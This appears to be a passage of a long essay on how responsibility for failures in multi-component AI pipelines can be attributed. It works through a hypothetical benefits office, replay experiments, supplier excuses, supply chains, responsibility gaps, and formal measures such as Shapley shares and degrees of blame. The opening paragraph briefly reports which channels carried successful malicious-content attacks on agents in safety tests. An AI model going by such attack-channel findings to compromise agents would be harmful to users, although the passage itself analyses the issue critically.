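Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that such a share can easily mislead. They analysed a set of safety tests in which malicious content reaches an agent through different channels. Responses from external services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the test designers had used this channel in 84.6% of the task pairs that could be classified (225 of 266). The result therefore mostly reflects how they built the tests, rather than a special vulnerability of agents to this channel.

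Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to run the counterfactual by saving the state of a run at some point, changing only the part of the agent's history that supposedly caused the failure, and letting the agent continue. The comparison is sound only if restoring the saved state recreates the original situation, which they found harder than it looks.

Researchers saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each state. The copies of each state always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would therefore have missed the problem. The saved states omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed.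 When the researchers saved this position too, every copy matched the original run. The experiment did not involve a language model, and the final outcome of the task never changed, so it is unclear how often this problem would lead to a wrong attribution in practice.

Some evidence suggests that replaying a run can overturn judgements made by reading its record. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes restarting coding runs from different points to find where the chance of success fell. The chance did not fall at 5 of the 10 tested steps that a human annotator had blamed, or at 9 of the 12 that a model had blamed. These samples are small, and the researchers could reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried. The two annotators agreed on only 15 of 30 failed runs.

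Replays can also test the connections between agents. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) freezes a run after several agents have written their reports, then continues it with a coordination mechanism intact, broken and restored. Because all three versions start from the same reports, a failure that occurs only when the mechanism is broken comes from the arrangement, not from the agents that wrote the reports. The benefits office could rerun the claimant's case with the same four components and an added rule that someone must ask for payslips before the Collector sends a demand. The claimant would not be billed in that rerun.

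### Damage inherited from earlier work

The cause of a failure may also lie in an earlier run. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 304 bugs grouped into 100 chains. Each chain came from a single software project and usually contained three bugs. In one condition, the researchers reset the code before each bug to include the correct fixes for all earlier bugs in the chain. In another, the agent started with the code left by the previous attempts but had no memory of them.

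The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs in the reset code but only 36.5% in the inherited code, averaged over seven models and three set-ups. They did about equally well on the first bug in both conditions. Later bugs were no harder than the first when the researchers reset the code, so the drop must come from what the agents inherited.

Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures to fix a second or third bug. In 318 of them (48%), the same model fixed the bug when it started from the reset code. They attribute all 318 to the inherited code, although agents vary between attempts and some may have failed by chance. Where they could trace the problem to a single file, the earlier agent had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much.

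In one chain, the correct fix for an early bug involved five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report mentioned. A later agent then edited the right file correctly and still failed its test. Someone who read only the later agent's transcript would look for an error that wasn't there. Giving the agents the full history of their earlier attempts hardly helped, raising the average to 36.9%.

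A component trained on records of wrongly paid debts picks up the errors in those records, and technicians could inspect every step of a new case without finding where the mistake came from.

An agent can do everything that a bug report asks for and still leave the code in a state that makes the next agent fail. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could have inferred from the earlier bug reports.

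### When the decisive error is nobody's fault

Suppose the benefits office has complete records and can replay the claimant's case perfectly. The technicians correct one step at a time and prove that the decisive error was the Matcher's figure of 1,000 a month. But the Matcher's contract required that figure, so it was an "error" only in the sense that a different output would have led to a better result.

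The transcript begins when the Reader opens a form, so it leaves out the decisions that someone might fairly criticise. Months earlier, people at the office had chosen this Matcher, connected it to the Assessor and approved the launch. If the investigation included these decisions, the earliest decisive one might be the purchase. If the investigation went back further, the earliest might be the decision to have employers report their workers' earnings only once a year. Choosing the earliest error is a convenient rule for people who repair software, but it gives no reason to stop at any particular point in this history.

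Even within a transcript, which step counts as the cause depends on the question being asked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step whose correction would have prevented the failure from the step where the run first went off course, which may come earlier. Formal measures of responsibility can spread the causal contribution over several steps instead of picking one, but someone still has to decide whose choices to include.

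In Thompson's terms, a perfect trace would settle the causal test for the components but not the volitional test. It would not show whether the Matcher's supplier knew that the office's claimants had irregular earnings, or whether the technicians had reason to check what "monthly income" meant on each side of the connection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore allows software to rank the likely decisive steps and group similar incidents, but requires a named human to decide when the result would assign responsibility within an organisation. For the demand of 4,000, that person would have to start by asking what the suppliers could have known about the pipeline, since each had built only one part of it.

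## Are the people who build the components responsible for the result?

The engineers who built the four components did not intend to bill a woman who owed nothing, and each supplier has excuses. The Matcher's supplier could argue that a competitor would have sold the office the same product, that the office's technicians chose to connect it to the Assessor, that nobody mentioned irregular earnings, or that the contract required an annual average. Thompson sorted such excuses by which of his two tests they challenge. For example, "Someone else would have done it" challenges the causal test, and "I could not have known" challenges the volitional test.

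### Four excuses

"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in organisations, where one employee or supplier can easily replace another. Thompson rejected this excuse because it would clear everybody. If three companies could have supplied an identical Matcher, each could excuse itself by naming the other two. According to Wikisum's notes, Thompson was more open to the defence that a replacement would have done worse, as with Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep someone more harmful out of it. The Matcher's supplier can't use this defence, because it did nothing to make its product less harmful than a competitor's.

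The supplier's better argument is that other people acted after it did. The technicians connected the Matcher to the Assessor, and an official approved the launch. Lawyers call such a step a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. Political advisers rely on the same idea when they put all the blame on the official who took their advice. Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, criticised three claims in their defence: that they did not cause the decision, that they did not intend the harm, and that giving advice was their only role. He thought each claim treats one feature of the relationship as the sole test of responsibility.

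People who usually excuse advisers still blame those who mislead the official. The Matcher's supplier comes close to doing this, since the Matcher reports "1,000 a month undeclared" when it has only divided an annual total by twelve. If the supplier had clearly labelled the figure as an average and the technicians had ignored the label, the office would bear most of the blame. The Reader's supplier is easier to excuse, because the Reader's output was correct and meant what it appeared to mean.

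The excuse "I could not have known" fails if the speaker should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely. Thompson added that the standard of negligence in large organisations should depend partly on how much the outcome matters to society. A supplier whose product helps decide who owes the government money therefore has to ask more questions than one whose product sorts the office's post. The Matcher's supplier was selling to a benefits office and could easily have found out that many claimants have irregular earnings. The Assessor's supplier had built a product around a rule about monthly earnings, so it should have asked whether the incoming figures were actual monthly earnings. The Collector's supplier could not check the amount, but it knew that some demands would be wrong and that people would need a way to dispute them. Only the Reader's supplier can easily plead ignorance.

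The same standard applies to individuals within a supplier. In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's 1987 book on political ethics, Dobel (1988) reports Thompson's view that people with more knowledge or resources bear more responsibility, and that this responsibility follows them from job to job. Thompson did not blame New York's mayor Abe Beame for the measures he had to take in a fiscal crisis he inherited. But Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director, and Thompson blamed him for the accounting practices that helped cause the crisis. Suppose an engineer wrote the Matcher's averaging code when officers still checked every discrepancy by hand, and she later manages its sale to an office that sends demands automatically. She learned about the code's limits in her previous job, so she can't plead ignorance of them in her new one.

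"I was following a specification" combines two excuses, "it's not my job" and "I had no choice". By Wikisum's account, Thompson accepted the first from people whose work is remote from the outcome, such as whoever runs the payroll at the Matcher's supplier. The second is weaker, because people with limited options are still responsible for how they use them. Thompson suggested that American regulators may have had to let oil companies take the greater risks of deep-water drilling, but could still have insisted on more spending on safety. The Matcher's supplier could not make employers report monthly earnings, and perhaps it could not afford to refuse the contract, but it could have added the word "average" to its output. The office that wrote the specification is responsible for choosing the method, but the supplier is still responsible for not disclosing what the method could not show.

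### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Thompson's tests depend on who did what and who knew what, which some habits of the computing industry make hard to establish. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. She started from Joel Feinberg's account, in which people are to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revised the barriers for machine learning.

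| Barrier | What it obscures | In 1996 | Added in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Who caused the harm | Several teams and companies contribute code, and faults can also lie in hardware or between systems | Developers reuse trained models that are themselves the work of many hands |
| "Bugs" | Whether anyone was at fault | People treat programming errors as natural hazards | People also treat statistical errors as inevitable |
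| Computer as scapegoat | Which human should answer | People blame the machine | People blame chance, or a guaranteed error rate |
| Ownership without liability | That the owner should answer at all | Vendors claim property rights and disclaim liability in their licences | Companies cite trade secrets to refuse audits, and blame users for misuse |

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the new forms of the second and third barriers with a hypothetical system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misses a tumour, its developers can reply that it is performing as promised. If its accuracy drops well below 94%, they can call the drop a bug. Either way they have an answer, although people chose the model, the data and the acceptable error rate. The benefits office's suppliers could likewise tell a wrongly billed claimant that their contracts allowed errors in 5% of cases. That reply would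 not explain the demand for 4,000, which was not a statistical error because the components would produce it every time.

Cooper and colleagues don't consider the barriers permanent. Many computer scientists treated discrimination by trained models as a problem they were expected to solve, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or as unavoidable, and they developed training methods to reduce it. Cooper and colleagues hope for similar progress elsewhere and recommend standards of care and audits at every stage of development, not only of the finished system. To catch the benefits office's mistake, auditors would also have to compare what the suppliers assumed about each other's data.

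### What AI engineers consider outside their job

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people with expertise in AI about how far they thought their responsibility extended. The participants came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects across North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The companies ranged from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. The researchers found participants partly through existing contacts and referrals, and all but one were men, so the study can't show how common the participants' reasoning is among engineers.

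Participants readily acknowledged that AI can do harm, but they nearly always saw it as another person's job to deal with it. Whom they had in mind depended on their own position:

- A participant who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. A customer might use the pipe for gun barrels, but he "didn't make the gun".
- An engineer who built translation demos from existing components did not take full responsibility for the framework he used. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and he placed final responsibility on the client who deployed the service.
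- A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was much closer to the users. He was glad that programme managers stood between them and the engineers, and his company was changing its process to keep him out of conversations with customers.

Many of these remarks sounded to Widder and Nafus like statements of fact, not attempts to escape blame. One participant had no working hours set aside for ethical questions. Another, who talked to customers, thought he might be better placed than an engineer to fill in an ethics assessment, but it was not his role. Several teams gave such paperwork to contractors. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, a 2019 study, had similarly found that its respondents wanted to prevent harm but ultimately left the main responsibility to their users.

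Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modular design. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into modules and hidden each module's internal details from the others, so that someone can work on one part without understanding the rest. This makes large projects manageable, but Widder and Nafus argue that it also teaches engineers to regard everything outside their module as somebody else's concern, including the people the finished system affects. A researcher who worked on military AI was concerned about biases he could measure in the weapons, but less about bias in his customers' decisions about whom to target.

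These findings weaken the excuse of ignorance more for companies than for individual engineers. A company that keeps its engineers away from customers helps create the ignorance it may later offer as an excuse. An engineer who joined after this arrangement was in place and has no time to look beyond it has a better excuse than the managers who chose it.

Some participants did act on what they saw. One engineer's team was asked to track the movements of garment workers, and she watched training videos of people who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The team put the project off until the client withdrew. Another team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection into facial recognition, although a determined user could still train a model to do it. Neither team could control what clients did elsewhere, but both had some influence over how their own work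 was used.

### Supply chains and products with many authors

A company that builds and sells a program can combine modules written by hundreds of people. It may not understand every part, but it has all the parts and decides when to change them. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that much AI no longer works this way. Companies increasingly offer components as online services that they continue to run themselves, and data passes between their systems. Several organisations produce the result together at the moment of use, and typically none of them controls the whole chain.

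Suppose the Reader reports a month as "blank" if the claimant left the box empty, and the Matcher skips blank months. The Reader's supplier then updates its model, which now reports an empty box as 0. The Matcher begins to treat people who forgot to fill in a box as if they had declared no income. If the office had installed its own copy of the Reader, nothing would have changed until its technicians installed the update. With an online service, the supplier can change the pipeline without anyone at the office doing anything, and may never have heard of the Matcher.

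Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation can't see the rest of its supply chain. The office knows its four suppliers, but the Reader's supplier may rent a language model from a second company, which may rent servers from a third. A provider can't foresee every use of its service, and its customers usually can't check how it trained and tested the model. A sound risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, and often nobody has both. The chain can also vary from case to case, as when a camera system calls a facial recognition service only after another service has detected a face.

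Some organisations in a chain also have more power than others. A large provider depends little on any one customer and can change its terms or withdraw its service, while the customer's whole product may depend on the provider. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want to divide responsibility unevenly. Some companies only supply supporting services that don't meaningfully affect the outcome, and those that do affect it are responsible only for the parts they control.

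How far back responsibility should go depends partly on the kind of software. In *On Using a Model for Downstream Responsibility*, Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller ask whether, when a bomb misses its target, the developers of a bought-in GPS driver (the software that operates the positioning device) share responsibility with those who wrote the targeting software. In their Fixed History Model, investigators take the earlier software as given, and responsibility stops with the people who used it. This suits general-purpose software, software close to the hardware, and cases where the developers could control who would use it, for instance by ensuring that users met professional standards. In their Chained History Model, responsibility can pass back to the earlier developers. This suits software that is risky, has a special purpose or handles sensitive data.

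The Matcher belongs under the Chained History Model, since it has a special purpose and processes people's income records. The Reader is harder to place, because it handles the same sensitive data but uses a general language model. Wolf and colleagues accept that their criteria can conflict and leave their relative priority to be judged case by case.

The supply-chain account explains why suppliers may not know of a risk, but it is a weaker excuse for the benefits office, which set up the chain and dealt directly with all four suppliers. It was therefore the one organisation that could easily have compared their specifications. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may not know of a risk: its suppliers keep information to themselves, they don't know of the risk either, or the risk arises only when their technologies interact. The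 paper still holds that organisation primarily responsible, but also proposes sharing responsibility with others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning in use can come to follow rules its manufacturer did not write and could not have foreseen. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator then has enough control to be responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

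Peter Königs replied in 2022 that believers in responsibility gaps have not made clear when such gaps occur. Unpredictability alone can't be enough to create one, since someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite but is still responsible for the bite. Wolf and colleagues likewise hold that developers should not release a learning system unless they are willing to take responsibility for its later behaviour. Königs also challenged believers in gaps to explain why a gap would be so bad. He considered the worries that gaps have harmful consequences and that autonomous weapons would violate the moral rules of war, and argued that neither justifies the alarm.

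Matthias's argument does not fit the benefits pipeline well, because the Matcher and the Assessor don't learn and always give the same output for the same input. No supplier foresaw what the combination would do, but the result was predictable. The suppliers' ignorance came from how the work was divided, and they might have resolved it by meeting. Under Thompson's standard, they did not need to predict this claimant's bill, only that a figure often means different things in components from different companies. Königs's doubt about when gaps occur is therefore justified here.

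Matthias's argument is stronger if people can predict each component but not the combination, even with all the specifications. This could happen if the pipeline retrains on its own results, or if several language models respond to one another over many steps. The people who launch such a pipeline usually know they can't predict it, so they may be responsible for launching it or for failing to limit what it can do. But suppose every supplier labelled its figures, the office compared the specifications and tested the pipeline on claimants with all kinds of earnings, and the pipeline still failed in a way nobody had reason to expect. Then everyone could truthfully plead ignorance, and no individual would be to blame.

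The office could still refund the claimant, since a refund does not require anyone to be at fault. This supports Königs's view that a responsibility gap need not be a disaster. Ignorance also stops being an excuse once the first claimant has complained and the office has confirmed the mistake, because the office then knows what the combination does, and so does every supplier it tells.

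## Can responsibility be divided among the contributors with nothing left over?

If the claimant has paid the 4,000 and the benefits office wants its suppliers to share the cost of refunding her, their payments must add up to 4,000. Formal measures of contribution can divide responsibility in the same way, as a fixed amount of which every contributor gets a share, but different measures give different shares even in simple cases.

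### Three measures of contribution

The but-for test, Thompson's ordinary causal test, gives a yes-or-no answer. It counts the Matcher, the Assessor and the Collector as causes of the false demand, but neither of Thompson's two clerks as a cause of the unlawful payment, because one approval was enough.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern treat responsibility as a matter of degree, measured from 0 to 1. They call a contribution critical if the outcome would not have happened without it. A contribution's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make it critical. A contribution that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, everyone who voted for the winner has degree 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, each voter has degree 1/6,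 because five others would have to switch sides to make that voter's vote critical.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total among the members of a group. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and give all the credit to the one whose arrival completes the outcome. A contributor's Shapley share is the fraction of all possible orders in which it gets the credit. As a formula, let v(S) = 1 if the group S is enough to produce the outcome and 0 if it is not. With n contributors, the share of contributor i is

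φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not include i.

If three components must all act for a false demand to go out, each is critical and has a degree of responsibility of 1. They can join in six orders, and the last to join completes the demand. Each component is last in two orders, so its Shapley share is 1/3. Either of the two clerks can approve the payment alone, so one would have to withdraw approval before the other became critical, and each has a degree of 1/2. The first clerk to join completes the payment, and each is first in one of the two orders, so each also has a Shapley share of 1/2.

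| Case | Contributor | But-for cause? | Degree | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three components must all act, and do | Each component | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |
| One of two approvals is enough, and both clerks approve | Each clerk | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three of five votes are enough, and all five vote yes | Each voter | No | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| The Matcher and at least one of two clerks must act, and all three do | Matcher | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |
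| | Each clerk | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The Shapley shares add up to 1 in every case, because the method assigns a total credit of 1 in each order. The degrees add up to 3 for the components, 1 for the two clerks, 5/3 for the voters and 2 in the last case.

Degrees can also add up to less than 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss an example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy is the only cause, so Billy's degree is 0. But Suzy's degree is 1/2, because her throw becomes critical only if Billy doesn't throw, and the total is then 1/2. If the model also allows for the possibility that Billy throws and misses, Suzy's degree rises to 1. The degree therefore depends on which alternatives the modeler is willing to consider.

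Shapley shares depend on similar choices. If leaving a component out means replacing its output with a correct one, the Reader's share is 0, because it reported the claimant's income correctly. If it means switching the component off, all four components have a share of 1/4, because no letter goes out without the Reader either. A supplier can also change the shares by repackaging its product. Under the first definition, if the Matcher's supplier sold the division and the subtraction as two components, there would be four necessary components with a share of 1/4 each. The supplier's total would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, although the software would do the same thing as before.

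Neither measure distinguishes the Matcher's odd way of calculating monthly income from the Collector's routine letter. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causality that accounts for what is normal or typical, since normality affects which causes people single out. Such a definition might give the Matcher more weight, but someone would first have to decide what counts as normal.

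### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

If one clerk takes a bribe and approves an unlawful payment alone, that clerk's degree of responsibility is 1. If a second corrupt clerk also approves it, the first clerk's degree drops to 1/2. But the first clerk has done the same thing, for the same reason and with the same knowledge, so the second bribe doesn't make the first clerk's conduct half as bad.

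The degree mainly measures how much an outcome depends on a single contribution. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check how well a system tolerates faults. If any one of three states of a program is enough to meet a requirement and all three are present, each has degree 1/3, and the program can survive the failure of two of them. For the false demand, the technicians can learn from the three degrees of 1 that a correction in any one of three places would have stopped the letter, but not which supplier should have known better.

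Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what a person believed before acting. It is the average of the degrees of responsibility that the person's action would have in each situation they considered possible, weighted by how likely they thought each situation was:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation).

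In their main example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the rest hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The same calculation works for the Matcher's supplier, which failed to label its figure as an average. Suppose a label would have prevented the false demand if the office sends demands automatically, but officers would have caught the mistake anyway if they check every case. The omission then has degree of responsibility 1 if demands are automatic and 0 if officers check them. If the supplier thought there was a 10% chance that the office sent demands automatically, its degree of blame is 0.1. If it should have put the chance at 90%,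 its degree of blame by that standard is 0.9.

The formula does not specify which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern describe a patient who dies after a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if only actual beliefs count. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure, which would make the degree of blame high. Thompson raised the same question of negligence about officials who plead ignorance.

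Degrees of blame have no fixed total. If the suppliers of all three components should have put the probability of a false demand at 90%, their degrees of blame add up to 2.7. If all three could reasonably have put it at 1%, the total is 0.03, which doesn't mean that 97% of the blame is missing. The refund, by contrast, is a fixed sum. The office could divide it using Shapley shares, but it would need to explain why that division is fair. The law can also make one party pay the whole sum, however the parties divide it among themselves.

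Even the degree of blame is not a full moral judgement, since it leaves out a person's intentions and alternatives. Chockler and Halpern write that President Truman was certainly in part to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally would also require considering what else he could have done. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measures of how far an AI system acted intentionally, for use after it has caused unintended harm. Such measures could help investigators understand what a component was doing, but its supplier's intentions and alternatives would still be a separate question.

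### When nobody is responsible

A responsibility void arises when none of the people who cause an outcome meets all the conditions for being responsible for it. Braham and van Hees set three:

- The person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- The person's action was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test.
- The person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a cause.

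The third condition does not require that the person could have prevented the outcome. The two friends who miss each other do not meet it, because neither place was a safer choice than the other.

The same thing can happen between two components. Suppose the Reader writes 3 April as 03/04 and the Matcher reads it as 4 March. If both conventions are equally common and neither supplier can find out which one the other uses, neither has a safer choice, and nobody is responsible for the mismatch. But if the Reader's supplier could have written the month as a word, it had a safer option and did not take it, so there is no void. The office can avoid many such voids by giving its suppliers a way to ask each other questions.

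The discursive dilemma may also produce voids. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, quotes a version from Philip Pettit in which a three-member committee of an employee-owned firm will impose a pay cut to fund safety measures if a majority votes yes on each of three issues. Each issue gets a majority, so the pay cut goes ahead, although every member votes no on at least one issue and would oppose the cut. Pettit concluded that no member is responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that each member could have voted no on all three issues. They call this a "normative" void because it exists only if it is wrong to vote tactically against one's real opinion.

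That reply works less well for AI components. A committee member may reasonably vote tactically, but the office would not want a component to report a false finding to change the result. The component also cannot be morally responsible for what it reports. It makes more sense to ask who chose the voting rule and whether they considered what results it would produce when components report their actual findings.

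Some voting procedures can produce voids even when tactical votes are allowed. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, studied procedures in which a group of at least three people votes on several criteria and the results determine its decision. They proved that voids can't occur if each criterion always counts in the same direction, as in the pay-cut case, where a yes on any issue can only help the cut to pass.

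A third kind of void arises when everyone has a justified but false belief that rules out what then happens. Braham and van Hees once thought voids had little practical importance, and argued in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that philosophers had been too quick to infer shortfalls in individual responsibility. They later accepted that their reasons for considering voids rare are not very convincing outside committees. Companies in a chain of AI suppliers may know much less about one another than committee members do.

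Their main theorem concerns decisions with at least three possible outcomes. It shows that no procedure can guarantee all of the following:

- Nobody is a dictator, who can force any outcome regardless of what others do.
- Someone is responsible for every feature of every outcome, so there are no voids.
- Everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for the same features, so responsibility is not fragmented.

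One of their examples, moved to the benefits office, shows how much the division of responsibility depends on what people do under a given rule. Three officials each vote to drop a case, ask for payslips or demand money. The office drops the case if any official votes to drop it. Otherwise, it asks for payslips if any official votes to ask for them. It demands money only if all three vote to do so. Suppose each official is certain that the others will vote to demand money. If all three do, each is responsible for every feature of the decision, and there is neither a void nor fragmentation. But if one official votes to drop the case, that official is responsible for every feature of the result, while the other two are responsible only for the fact that the office did not ask for payslips.

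The theorem shows only that any procedure without a dictator can produce a void or fragmentation, not that it always will. It also covers only individuals, so it does not rule out a group being responsible. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, because a void would let the people who run an institution escape responsibility for serious harm. Under their approach, the Matcher's supplier can be responsible for the missing label and the Assessor's supplier for not asking what the figure meant, and no one has to add these into a single total.

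### Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, do require a single total. They model groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and give each member, human or artificial, a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. The shares must satisfy four axioms:

1. **Attributability:** a member has a share only if its action had a causal effect on the outcome.
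2. **Foreseeability bound:** a member's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that member knew and did.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum above zero.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability that the agent does something its human supervisor would not approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

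The theorem also requires a feedback cycle, in which influence runs in a circle through at least one human and one AI agent. In the paper's hospital example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment recommender, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model. C_min is the smallest such cycle in the system, and |C_min| is the number of humans and AI agents in it, which is three in the hospital example.

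Let a be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such a cycle. The theorem states that no set of shares can satisfy all four axioms if

a > 1 − 1/|C_min|.

The threshold is 0.5 for a cycle of two, about 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. Tibebu and Shemtaga call it the accountability horizon, a term that Cobbe and colleagues use in a different sense.

The proof has four steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the cycle, so attributability gives everyone else a share of 0.
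2. Each member's ability to foresee such an outcome depends on AI agents it can't fully predict. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that nobody's foresight exceeds 1 − a, so nobody's share does either.
3. The shares of all the members therefore add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − a).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if a is above the threshold.

The threshold is the point where the cap on each share falls below an equal share. In a cycle of three with an autonomy of 0.7, each member's share can be at most 0.3, but an equal share would be 1/3. The shares therefore total at most 0.9, which leaves at least 0.1 that no member can take. This contradiction doesn't depend on non-vacuity.

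None of Tibebu and Shemtaga's three invented examples exceeds the threshold as first described. The AI agents in the hospital's cycle have a minimum autonomy of only 0.175. A trading firm with ten human staff and eight AI agents comes close, at 0.621 against a threshold of 0.667, but crosses it only if the agents' autonomy rises to 0.7.

They also simulated 3,000 systems, each with five humans and five AI agents, with random connections and random levels of autonomy. No system below the threshold had a shortfall, and every system above it did, except those without a feedback cycle. Since they calculated the shortfall with the theorem's formula, the simulation tests their code and the model's consistency. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model describes real systems.

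### How much of the conflict the axioms build in

Suppose one technician writes a simple program that sends out demands, with no AI agents and no feedback. She has good reason to think that there is a 10% chance of a false demand in a particular case, and the program sends one. Because she is the only person involved, completeness requires her share of the responsibility to be 1, but the foreseeability bound limits it to 0.1. The other nine-tenths can't be assigned to anyone, even though she made every decision.

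The conflict arises because a probability and a share are different things. A 10% risk can be a good reason to blame someone less than if they had been certain of the harm, but it does not follow that someone else must bear the other 90%. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the bound as a form of the principle that "ought" implies "can". That principle explains why people aren't to blame for what they could not foresee, but not why someone who knowingly took a 10% risk can be responsible for at most 10% of the result.

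Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that acceptable shares always exist below the threshold, but the technician's case contradicts this. They assume that the members' caps add up to at least 1. But low autonomy only raises the upper limit on what people could foresee, without guaranteeing that they foresee it.

The bound of 1 − a on foresight is doubtful. If four out of five letters are wrong, anyone who knows this can expect a wrong letter with probability of about 0.8, however unpredictable the AI agents are. An intermediate formula in the paper's appendix includes the overall probability of the outcome, but the final bound omits it. The bound is more plausible for narrowly described outcomes, such as a demand for exactly 4,000 to this claimant. Thompson's point about causes applies here too, since the description of the outcome affects who can count as responsible for it.

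The model's account of who can have a share is also questionable. It assigns all the responsibility for some outcomes to members of the cycle, which leaves out the official who approved the launch and the suppliers who built the components, even though the cycle would not exist without them. Yet it allows AI agents to take shares, although they can't pay compensation or deserve blame. If only humans could take shares and the cycle had one human member, that person would need a share of 1 but could have at most 1 − a, so the axioms would conflict at any level of autonomy above zero.

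### One-way pipelines and group responsibility

The benefits office's four components work in a fixed order, and a person's response to a letter does not affect how they process that case. Because the office has no feedback cycle, the theorem does not apply to it. Tibebu and Shemtaga's own third example has the same structure. Officials review the output of four AI systems, which draft policy, summarise public comments and do similar work, but the systems receive no feedback within the same round of decisions, so the theorem would not apply however autonomous they were. If the benefits office supervised its components closely, their autonomy would be near zero, and adding a feedback cycle would not take them over the threshold.

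Retraining could introduce feedback, as when a component learns from claimants' payments whom to check next. Whether this counts as a cycle depends on the period under study, since the model assumes that the connections stay fixed during the analysis. If it does count, the claimants become members of the cycle, and their payments affect whom the office checks next. The four axioms would then allow a wrongly billed claimant to receive a share of responsibility for the next false demand.

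Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only what Tibebu and Shemtaga call "single-locus" accountability, meaning shares for individual members, not a single responsible person. They suggest giving shares to coalitions instead, perhaps with an extended form of the Shapley value. The suppliers of the Matcher and the Assessor could then share responsibility as a pair for interpreting "monthly income" differently. Tibebu and Shemtaga write that the impossibility would disappear if the first axiom required only that the group as a whole had caused the outcome.

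If an organisation above the threshold insists on dividing responsibility into individual shares, it must reduce its AI agents' autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or give people shares that don't match what they caused and could foresee. For example, it might designate a human overseer who must answer for the outcome even if that person had no effect on it.

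## Does naming one person as owner solve the problem?

The benefits office could name one person to own the pipeline and answer for every demand it sends, instead of dividing responsibility among its suppliers. The claimant with the bill for 4,000 would then know whom to ask. Without an owner, the Collector's supplier can refer her to the Assessor's supplier, who can refer her to the Matcher's, and each can truthfully say its component did what the contract required.

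Ownership also encourages a person to look at the whole system. Someone who expected to explain wrong demands in person would have had good reason to compare the four specifications before the launch, and to stop the letters after the first justified complaint.

Naming a human owner also makes it harder to blame the machine. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous" behaviour draws attention away from the humans who trained it, set its permissions and approved its use.

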